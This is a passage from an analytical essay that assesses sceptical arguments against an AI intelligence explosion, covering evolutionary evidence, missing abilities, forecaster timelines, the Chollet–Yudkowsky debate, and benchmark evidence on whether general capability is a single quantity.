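Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that the human mind depends on a complex system, whose parts interact in ways that keep changing with its surroundings. Nobody can write down equations that predict such a system adequately, and a computer can run only what somebody can express mathematically, so they conclude that no computer will have general intelligence. The weak step is the inference that if nobody can model the brain, nobody can match what it does. Nobody can model a grandmaster's brain either, yet chess programs have beaten grandmasters for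 decades. Landgrebe and Smith would say that chess is a closed world, whereas real life keeps producing situations unlike any in the training data. This is a serious point about how well machines generalise, but it can't prove that machines can't learn to handle such situations, because people also have only past experience to learn from.

### What evolution says about the difficulty

Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce one species with human-level intelligence. A sceptic can reasonably take this as evidence that the problem is extremely hard. Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec drew the opposite conclusion, because evolution produced that intelligence without foresight. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine whether the history supports either conclusion.

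Evolution's four billion years are a poor measure of how hard general intelligence is to build. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion of those years, and engineers with electrical power don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. Most natural selection acted on traits that had little to do with intelligence, such as those that help immune systems fight parasites and parasites evade them.

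But evolution also ran an enormous number of trials. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons between them. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, within one year, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation of each neuron was. (Their own inputs seem to give a lower end nearer 10^34, which doesn't change the conclusion.) The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16, and a century of Moore's law would not have closed the gap. Engineers could avoid many of evolution's inefficiencies, but nobody knows whether that would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. So the argument that people could rerun evolution on a computer fails, or at least nobody can show that it works. Today's developers instead start from text that an intelligent species has already written.

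#### Why our own existence proves little

Chalmers put less weight on the evidence from evolution after Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that every civilisation will find intelligence in its own past, however rarely it evolves. They call this an observation selection effect. In their extreme case, human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The same effect weakens the sceptic's inference from a single success on a single planet, because that is all any civilisation could expect to see in its own history, even if intelligence evolves quite easily.

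How much evidence remains depends on an unsettled dispute about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some relevant kind. Every evolved civilisation finds that intelligence evolved in its past, so this finding is not evidence of how difficult that was. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that one's own existence favours theories on which there are many observers. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers, so people who accept this assumption should be almost certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that these people should stay confident even if all the other evidence favoured the theory that intelligence is hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one. This is a strong conclusion about biology to reach without biological evidence,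 and Shulman and Bostrom accept that many readers will object to it.

#### Octopuses, crows and locks

Under the first assumption, biologists can still learn something from traits that evolved more than once, because the selection effect only guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved memory, tool use and large nervous systems. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence independently. Evolving a crow's nervous system from a worm's therefore can't require astronomical luck, provided that these animals' brains are similar to ours in the ways that matter.

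The timing of evolution also limits how many lucky steps there could have been. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with people who each have one hour to open several locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, the easy locks take their usual few seconds, but the hard ones all take about equally long on average, whether they would typically need ten hours or a million years, because anyone who took longer than the hour failed. The time left at the end is also about as long. Earth probably has around a billion habitable years left, so the hard steps in our past were probably hundreds of millions of years apart, and there can't have been many. In Hanson's model with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of planets like Earth that produced intelligence would have done so this early. Two hard steps in the six million years since our ancestors split from the chimpanzees' would be very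 unlikely.

One hard step in that period is still possible, and it would be the one that matters most here. Shulman's slides on the same subject list three explanations for clever octopuses, crows and elephants: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such animals, it may be a hard step beyond them, or the wormlike ancestor may already have had an unusually lucky brain design. The essay *Limits to Learning* observes that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins and apes all seem to have stopped at about the same level, and that only humans went past it. This fits the second explanation, but it also fits the possibility that the first species to reach human-level intelligence prevents others from following, as humans may have done by taking over the planet and driving their closest relatives extinct.

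If the hard step in the evolution of intelligence was language, or the ability to build up knowledge over generations, AI developers have avoided much of it because they train their models on the results. The evolutionary record rules out many ways in which intelligence could be extremely hard to build, but it doesn't show how many years the engineering will take.

### Abilities that machines still lack

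Sceptics who work on AI usually name something specific that it lacks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human-level general intelligence, was still about a decade away. One of his reasons was that models lack continual learning. A person who starts a job learns its peculiarities over several months, but a model begins each conversation much as it began the last. This is because developers set a model's weights during training and then freeze them, as Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains, so everyone uses the same version. Chollet compares such models to static databases and calls them "inherently poor at adaptation".

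Developers have worked around this with harnesses that let a model write notes and read them later, models that can take in much longer documents than before, and new versions every few months. But notes are a poor substitute for skill learned through practice. This gap seems to have narrowed the least of those that sceptics name.

The French magazine *Alliancy* reported in September 2026 that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that text contains too little about the physical world, and that people learn from far fewer examples than machines do. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about twenty hours of practice.

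Training a model still takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so LeCun's complaint holds for training. Once trained, though, a model can often learn a new rule from a few examples, and this ability has improved quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out, rose from under 1 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September on ARC Prize's standard set-up. A model that learns fast within a session may be good enough for a lot of research, even if its training was inefficient.

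The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable because they fail unpredictably when a problem differs from their training data. In September 2026 he disputed claims that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, amounted to AGI. Even small error rates matter in long tasks because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, will complete a hundred-step task only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. A modest improvement in reliability can turn a system that rarely finishes a job into one that usually does.

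AI models have become far more reliable on tests. METR measures this by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled human would take. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that the horizon for a 50 per cent success rate on certain software tasks has doubled every three to four months since 2024. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI, and found slower progress on real work at OpenAI. The length of tasks that AI could handle there at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam suggests that the tests favour tidy tasks, because a computer must be able to mark them. He used little or no data from Anthropic,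 which had not released figures in the same detail, so the slow growth at OpenAI may not be typical of the industry.

Karpathy's reaction shows how uneven the change has been. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* that by December 2025, two months after Karpathy's forecast, Karpathy had tried the newest coding agents and written that his profession was "being dramatically refactored". He was talking about programming, so he could be astonished by progress there and still expect general intelligence to take a decade without contradicting himself.

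### Does human data set a ceiling?

Another worry is that systems trained on human output will stall near the human level. In pretraining, a network predicting a mediocre proof scores best by reproducing it, flaws included. If all the network's knowledge comes from people, it isn't obvious how it could discover what nobody knows. Such a ceiling would undermine the case for an intelligence explosion, because AI systems would stop improving at about the level where they were supposed to start driving further progress.

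The ceiling is somewhat above the level of any one person. A model that had absorbed the abilities of the best chemist, the best lawyer and the best programmer would surpass all three overall, even if it were no better than each of them in their own field. Chalmers's AI+ might not require much more ability than such a model would have, but AI++ certainly would.

Reinforcement learning provides a more direct answer, since it rewards a system for succeeding at a task even if no human has done it before. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any human player. Developers later applied reinforcement learning to language models. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems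 that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10 per cent to about 25 per cent since the start of 2025. The improvement came largely without bigger training runs.

Results in mathematics have since gone well past the proposed ceiling. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the field's most famous open problem. Williams reports that others have independently verified the proof, which is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A human mathematician took part, so the result doesn't measure what Claude could have done alone. But no human had proved the hypothesis in more than 160 years, and a system that could only repeat what people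 already knew would have been little help.

Mathematics, however, is one of the subjects that are easy to grade automatically. In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz says that AI systems "remain remarkably bad" at writing. Nobody has a program that can tell a good essay from a competent one, so developers rely on human judgement, which again raises the worry about a human ceiling. The evidence by late 2026 therefore suggests a ceiling that depends on how well people can grade the work. How much this would limit a machine that does AI research depends on how much of that research has results that can be checked.

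### How forecasters weigh the difficulty

Forecasts of AGI differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters define it differently. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. Someone who held both views would put the chance by 2050 at only 40 per cent.

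The AI Futures Project is at the other extreme. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which roughly means that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work. The second is closer to the institute's definition, and the dates forecast for it are still far earlier. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the question about the "first general AI system" requires, among other things, that the machine assemble a model car, so a delay in robotics would postpone the answer whatever happened in software.

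| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", a set of language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 |
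| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system", which includes robotic assembly | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65 per cent before 2028, on the same condition |

Only the AI Futures forecasts in the table were made after METR estimated, in November 2026, that AI progress at Anthropic was running about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues call that estimate the biggest single influence on their new dates. Some of their disagreement with the other forecasters may therefore be due to when the forecasts were made. However, Mother Jones points out in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence,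 so few outsiders can check it. Mowshowitz, who is deeply worried about AI, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

The group's forecasts have also moved a good deal. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The following April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should revise their estimates when evidence arrives, but revisions this large suggest that nobody has a good measure of how far away these milestones are.

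Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original method extended the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached the level needed to automate coding. But they didn't know what that level was, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters can therefore agree on how fast the time horizon is growing and still disagree by decades about when coding will be automated.

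Cautious forecasters have a poor recent record of predicting AI's test results. Williams recalls that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. This is a good reason to expect more surprises on tests, but a weaker reason to expect AI to automate whole occupations, since Naam's figures suggest that its performance in ordinary work lags behind its test results. A date of 2050 looks too late for the automation of AI research. But a date well after 2030 is still easy to defend for AI that can do every non-physical job better than nine out of ten professionals.

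### Would a later explosion be less likely, or more abrupt?

Delay alone would not stop the feedback loop, but it would leave more time for something else to stop it. Governments might agree to limit AI research, or a war might destroy the supply of chips. Chalmers's argument excludes such events, which he calls defeaters, so a longer wait doesn't weaken the argument, but it does make an intelligence explosion less likely.

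The difficulty of reaching human-level intelligence may also indicate how hard it will be to go further. If researchers get there only after decades of slow, expensive improvements, the next improvements will probably be slow and expensive too. But if they were missing only one idea, the delay is much weaker evidence about later progress. Bostrom gives the example of a system that lacks a single insight. Such a system might be superhuman in most other respects by the time someone supplies that insight.

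The same distinction affects how abrupt an explosion would be. Muehlhauser and Salamon describe a "computing overhang", in which hardware keeps getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence remains out of reach. When the software arrives, a huge stock of computers is ready to run it. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in ordinary computers has historically grown tenfold about every 6.7 years. At that rate, after a twenty-year delay the same budget could run roughly a thousand times as many artificial researchers on their first day.

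This calculation assumes that the delay doesn't increase the computing power the final system needs. If human-level AI is late because it requires enormous computers, there will be no spare computing power when it arrives. Developers already use as much computing power as they can afford to train their largest models, which makes a surplus for training less likely, though running copies of a finished model takes much less than training it did. Hardware also can't keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely. The AI Futures Project expects growth in both computing power and the number of human researchers to slow over time. During a long delay, human researchers would also keep making AI software more efficient, leaving fewer easy gains for AI systems to find, so the acceleration could end sooner even if it began more suddenly.

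Which ability turns out to be missing would also matter. If the obstacle is continual learning and someone solves it in 2040 with one new training method, millions of copies of an AI could begin learning on the job within weeks. If the obstacle is reliability, error rates will probably fall gradually, and AI will take over longer and longer pieces of research in the years before it can do all of the work.

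## The argument that intelligence is not one quantity that can be raised

Continual learning and reliability are particular abilities, and a machine can lack them while having others. Some sceptics think there are only particular abilities, and that "general intelligence" doesn't name anything a machine could have a thousand times as much of. If they are right, Good's third premise fails, however quickly machines overtake people at particular tasks. François Chollet made the best-known case for this view in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

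### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet opens with a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It shows that no problem-solving method beats random search on average across all possible problems. Chollet concludes that general intelligence does not exist and that all intelligence is specific to particular problems.

Coin flips show why the theorem is true. Twenty flips can produce about a million different sequences. Suppose the first 19 flips are all heads. Two of the million sequences begin that way, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so if all sequences are equally likely, the first 19 flips don't help predict the last. The same is true for any other first 19 flips. Every prediction rule, however clever, is therefore right half the time, the same as guessing.

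To treat all sequences as equally likely is to assume that the past is no guide to the future. In the real world, a coin that has come up heads 19 times running probably has two heads. Yudkowsky's example of a rule that takes advantage of this is Laplace's rule of succession. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it sets

$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives a one-half chance of heads. After four heads and no tails, it gives five sixths. Another rule might always put the chance at 73 per cent. If that is the coin's true bias, the fixed rule predicts better at first, but Laplace's rule does about as well within a couple of hundred flips. If the true figure is 7 per cent, the estimate from Laplace's rule moves towards it, while the fixed rule stays wrong. Laplace's rule also misses some patterns. If the flips repeat the sequence heads, tails,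 tails, it settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every flip. The extreme case of a general method is Solomonoff induction, an ideal that covers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to shorter programs, but that no real computer could run.

Each of these methods handles a wider range of patterns than the one before, and none does much worse when the flips are random. The methods can therefore be ranked from less to more general. The theorem doesn't rule out such a ranking, because nearly all the problems it averages over have no pattern to find. Yudkowsky is right on this point. If the theorem ruled out machines more generally capable than people, it would also rule out people being more generally capable than octopuses. The theorem does show that every learner needs some assumptions about the world, and that a learner with the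 wrong ones will fail.

### Bodies, geniuses and libraries

Chollet also argues from the intelligent systems we know. He writes that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days on the sea floor, and children raised in the wild never acquire language. He concludes that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and an upbringing, so improving the brain alone cannot raise it indefinitely, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt cannot indefinitely raise its output.

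Yudkowsky replies that people can fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, although their ancestors did neither. In his view, the human brain solves a broader problem than the octopus's brain does. He explains the wild children by arguing that human children have always had other humans around them, so evolution did not select for brains that could develop without them. He adds that a mind that needs some experience may not need much, and that an AI that took three days to master an octopus's body would hardly be held back by the delay.

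He is right that breadth comes in degrees. The conveyor belt analogy is harder to dismiss. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* objected that, by this reasoning, a faster processor couldn't speed up a computer unless the keyboard were upgraded too. The objection is fair, but people do buy faster processors and find that the disk was the slow part. Whether a better brain helps depends on what else limits the work, and neither analogy can show what those limits are in AI research.

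Chollet next asks why people with exceptional IQs don't solve problems that everyone else finds impossible, if brains are what matters. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he suggested that plenty of people may be as gifted as Einstein but never meet the right problem at the right time. Yudkowsky answers that humans are all much alike. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than average, so we can infer little from the modest advantages of clever people about what a brain that large or fast could do, just as we couldn't infer from the cleverest chimpanzee that no human could build a rocket.

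This refutes the idea that human talent marks an upper limit. The patent clerk example needs a better reply, because talent does achieve nothing without a problem to work on. But this difficulty is smaller for machines that do AI research, because their owner would have a long list of problems and could assign a thousand copies to each.

Chollet claims that most human intelligence lies outside brains, in books, tools and institutions. He expects that civilisation as a whole will eventually build superhuman AI, but that no single AI will then be able to build a better one, "no more than any of us can". Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, which needed only three days to surpass everything human civilisation had learned about Go. He also cites the online match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together.

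Neither example generalizes well. Go has fixed rules, so a program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, but AI researchers have no such substitute for training a large model. Although crowds combine their abilities badly at chess, in science they have achieved far more than any individual could have. Yudkowsky gives a better answer in passing: "It can't eat the Internet?" Developers have since trained their models on a good part of it. If human intelligence is mostly in libraries, then it is mostly in the form that models can learn from most easily, and every copy of a model starts out with it. Chollet's premise therefore counts against his conclusion, except for knowledge that nobody has written down.

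Chollet's last argument is that self-improving loops are everywhere and don't explode. Better robots build better robots, and rich investors get richer, but some other part of the system always becomes a bottleneck. Science, he says, makes only linear progress despite rapidly growing effort. Yudkowsky calls the argument about bottlenecks "falsified by a graph of world GDP", which has grown exponentially because people find ways round them. He largely concedes the point about recent science, but blames the slow progress on bureaucracy without giving evidence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), who agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make better tools.

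World output compounds, so the claim that nothing real compounds is false. But an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes more than two decades to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion. This exchange therefore favours neither side. The bottleneck argument is the strongest part of the essay, and it would be just as strong if intelligence were a single quantity like height.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

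The dispute about specialisation resumed in December 2025. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun had told a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which only seems general to humans. He had earlier called the term AGI "kind of a misnomer" in a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

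Hassabis argued that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean doing well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Brains are general, in his view, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, sets out his side. LeCun and his co-authors doubt that brains have this power even in principle. They argue that if brains do have it, real people still have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a sliver of the possible problems. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but programs that are not especially hard to write play far better, so people call him good only because other people are so bad at chess.

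Goldfeder and colleagues have the better argument about the brain. A cheap laptop can also compute anything computable, given enough time and memory, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. But the two sides largely agree that people can learn an impressive range of things, and that this range is a tiny part of what is possible. They also had fairly similar views of current AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis said at Davos the following month that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

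The paper then argues that specialised AI will beat general AI. An approach that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better at them. The paper presents this as another lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, but the argument depends on the limit on energy, and it assumes that work on one task doesn't help with the others. If learning mathematics also makes a system better at physics, a broad system can use less energy to learn both than two specialised systems would.

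LeCun and his co-authors propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. AI research is one of those things, so a machine that met this definition could take over the work of improving AI. LeCun's objection to the word "general" is therefore not an argument against an intelligence explosion.

### Can anyone define a single scale?

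Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that counts both men among its authors, use it to give meaning to the idea that one machine is more intelligent than another. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The sum runs over every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate, each with its own goal. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $\mu$. Simpler environments count for more, and an environment that needs a program ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

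So a single scale of general intelligence is a coherent idea, but it isn't a usable test because no computer can calculate the score. The weights also depend on which programming language the programs are written in, and an average over all computable worlds may have little to do with usefulness in ours. Genewein and colleagues treat the score as a guide for thinking and expect real systems to be jagged, with abilities far above human level in some areas and below it in others.

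The scale also has a maximum, which an ideal agent called AIXI reaches by definition. AIXI plans using Solomonoff induction, and no learner can need less data on average. Approximating AIXI by brute force takes very rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal step up the scale. So even if intelligence is one quantity and computing power grows exponentially, intelligence need not explode. Cleverer algorithms might do much better than brute force, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

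In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh raises the question of how to choose a scale for measuring intelligence, which also troubled Ord, only as a quibble. He supposes that some reasonable measure exists and argues that mach​ines still wouldn't show runaway growth on it. He thought superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away and doubted only the runaway growth.

Walsh argues that speed alone won't produce greater intelligence, because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on faster chips, but a weaker one to the idea of speeding up a system that can already do research, since a chess player who thinks faster does play better. Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point, because it is only one place on a range that runs from cockroaches upwards. Bostrom started from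 the same premise but concluded that machines would pass through the human range quickly. The human level still matters to Good's argument because humans currently do the AI research.

Walsh's favourite is what he calls the meta-intelligence argument, that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Neural networks learned to recognise speech, but this ability did nothing to improve neural networks, which people had to do themselves. Similarly, anyone can learn a new skill, but hardly anyone can learn to learn much faster. This was a fair description of every AI system when Walsh wrote, but it fits less well now that AI systems write programs. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that has found better circuits for chips and faster ways of multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. These discoveries improve the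 algorithms and hardware that neural networks run on, though the improvements are small and people chose what to improve.

Walsh also expects hard limits, because some problems are intractable. Suppose a planning problem takes twice as long to solve for every item added. A computer a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more items in the same time. Walsh acknowledges that such results usually concern the worst case and that approximate methods often work well enough in AI. Nobody has shown whether designing better AI is a problem of this kind, and limits could lie just above the human level or far beyond it.

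### Intelligence as a social product

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas agree with Chollet that intelligence is "not a single quantity" and that much of it belongs to groups, but they still expect an intelligence explosion. In their account, earlier explosions came from new ways of pooling thought, such as language and writing, while individual brains stayed much the same. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy that his accounts made possible. They expect the next explosion to come likewise from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, and compare it to the growth of a city.

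Their experimental evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In an earlier study, they found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce what amounts to an argument among several points of view, with questions and corrections. The models learned to do this although developers rewarded them only for correct answers, and prompting them to do it more improved their accuracy on hard problems.

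This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning. It counts less clearly against the idea of a single powerful mind, because all the voices come from one network, and the same result could be described as one system learning to check its work. The historical argument has a similar gap. Even if groups are what think, a company could assemble a group entirely out of AI agents. Genewein and colleagues list this among their routes to superintelligence, while admitting that researchers understand such collectives poorly. Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of the mixture, but they don't explain why the mixture would always outperform a group of machines, or estimate how fast such a society would improve. Their view changes what kind of system would undergo an intelligence explosion, but leaves open whether one would happen.

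### Do a model's abilities rise together?

Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general intelligence, *g*. In typical studies, a single factor accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the differences in people's scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that this factor could be a summary of the scores, with no single ability behind it. Scores might be correlated because the tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills, or because developing one skill helps develop others.

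AI models show the same pattern. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI analyzed benchmarks created since 2023 and found that one factor accounted for about half the variation between models. All the benchmarks, from graduate-level science questions to programming, contributed to it positively. Models that scored high on a second, much weaker factor were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognized this pattern as Claude, hence "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on making its Claude models good at programming, which had not made them exceptional at mathematics.

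How much a common factor proves depends on which models one compares. Among children aged three to fifteen, shoe size predicts vocabulary very well, because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models have had more compute and better data than older ones, so they do better at nearly everything. Epoch AI makes this caveat about its own figures, which show a typical rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (1 would mean that both benchmarks ranked the models identically).

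Krakauer deals with this partly by looking at one period at a time. He uses four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, programming and two levels of mathematics.

| Period | Models | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the factor weakened once developers began to train models specially for reasoning, which made scores on the harder mathematics benchmark less correlated with scores on the other three. The finding would be important if it held up, but four models are too few to support it. With so few, one factor must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated, and it will usually explain much more. He calls the results provisional. Earlier researchers also disagreed about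 how many factors underlie language models' scores. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one group found three and another found only one.

Epoch describes two worlds that would both produce scores like these. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. The first language models looked like evidence for the deep world, since training them to predict ordinary web text made them better at many language tasks than programs built for those tasks. The second factor looks like slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' current spending on practice tasks for particular industries does too, although they might spend that money even if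 the training carried over widely to other tasks.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's 2017 essay denied that general intelligence exists, but two years later he proposed a way to measure something close to it. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. By this definition, a program that plays decent chess after ten games is more intelligent than one that becomes highly skilled only after a billion. Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense, but within a given range of tasks one system can be more intelligent than another, so AI researchers could try to raise this quantity.

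His test for it, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. The solver must infer each puzzle's rule from a few worked examples. Language models did very badly at first, and one of the best still solved only about 5 per cent in mid-2024. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In a 2025 comment that Simon Willison reposted, Chollet had already played down the importance of passing, calling the test the "simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles, the best systems scored in single digits when it came out in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 77 per cent within a year.

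ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games, and scores fell sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had solved 98 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, scored 0.37 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, so that is the figure to compare with other models. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

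The collapse is some of the best public evidence on whether abilities carry over, and it supports the sceptics. Near-perfect skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle was almost no help with another. But the games also require exploration and memory, which the grids don't, so the model may have lacked only one or two abilities. The scores recovered in six months, which is evidence against such gaps being permanent. Nobody outside the companies can tell how the scores recovered. If developers trained their models on thousands of similar games, the models gained what Chollet calls skill, and their intelligence may not have changed much.

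The gap between Astra's two scores fits Chollet's 2017 essay well, because the same model scored 37 percentage points higher in a better environment. But engineers built that environment in software, which AI systems can already help write, so the gap is weaker support for his conclusion.

### Testing whether gains carry over

The disagreement would be much smaller if researchers knew how far training in one field improves performance in others. Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual for AI models and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, which could make the gaps look bigger than they are.

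A developer could run a cleaner test by taking two copies of one model and giving only one of them a large amount of extra training in mathematics and programming. It would then compare the copies on work that neither had practised, such as planning a biology experiment or finding the flaw in a contract. If the copy with extra training gained nearly as much on this work as in mathematics, that would be strong evidence for the deep world. If it gained almost nothing, each ability would need its own data and practice.

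Such a test should distinguish skills from the methods used to learn them. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it had to learn each game separately, and what it learned about Go did not help it play chess. A better learning method can therefore help in every field even if no skill carries over, as long as each field has something to learn from.

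The result would bear on Chalmers's restated argument, which requires only one self-amplifying ability but assumes that other abilities rise with it. In the deep world, AI that got better at AI research would also get better at medicine and diplomacy. In the contingent world, AI could improve explosively at programming, where a computer can check the work, but remain mediocre for years at tasks that take a human expert a month to judge.

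## The argument that each improvement is harder than the last

Even if AI only had to get better at programming, an intelligence explosion could fail, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than machines' ability to find them. People who argue this way can accept that general intelligence is real, that someone will build a machine that has it, and that the machine will take over AI research. They can point to decades of data showing that other kinds of research have become harder.

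### Allen's complexity brake

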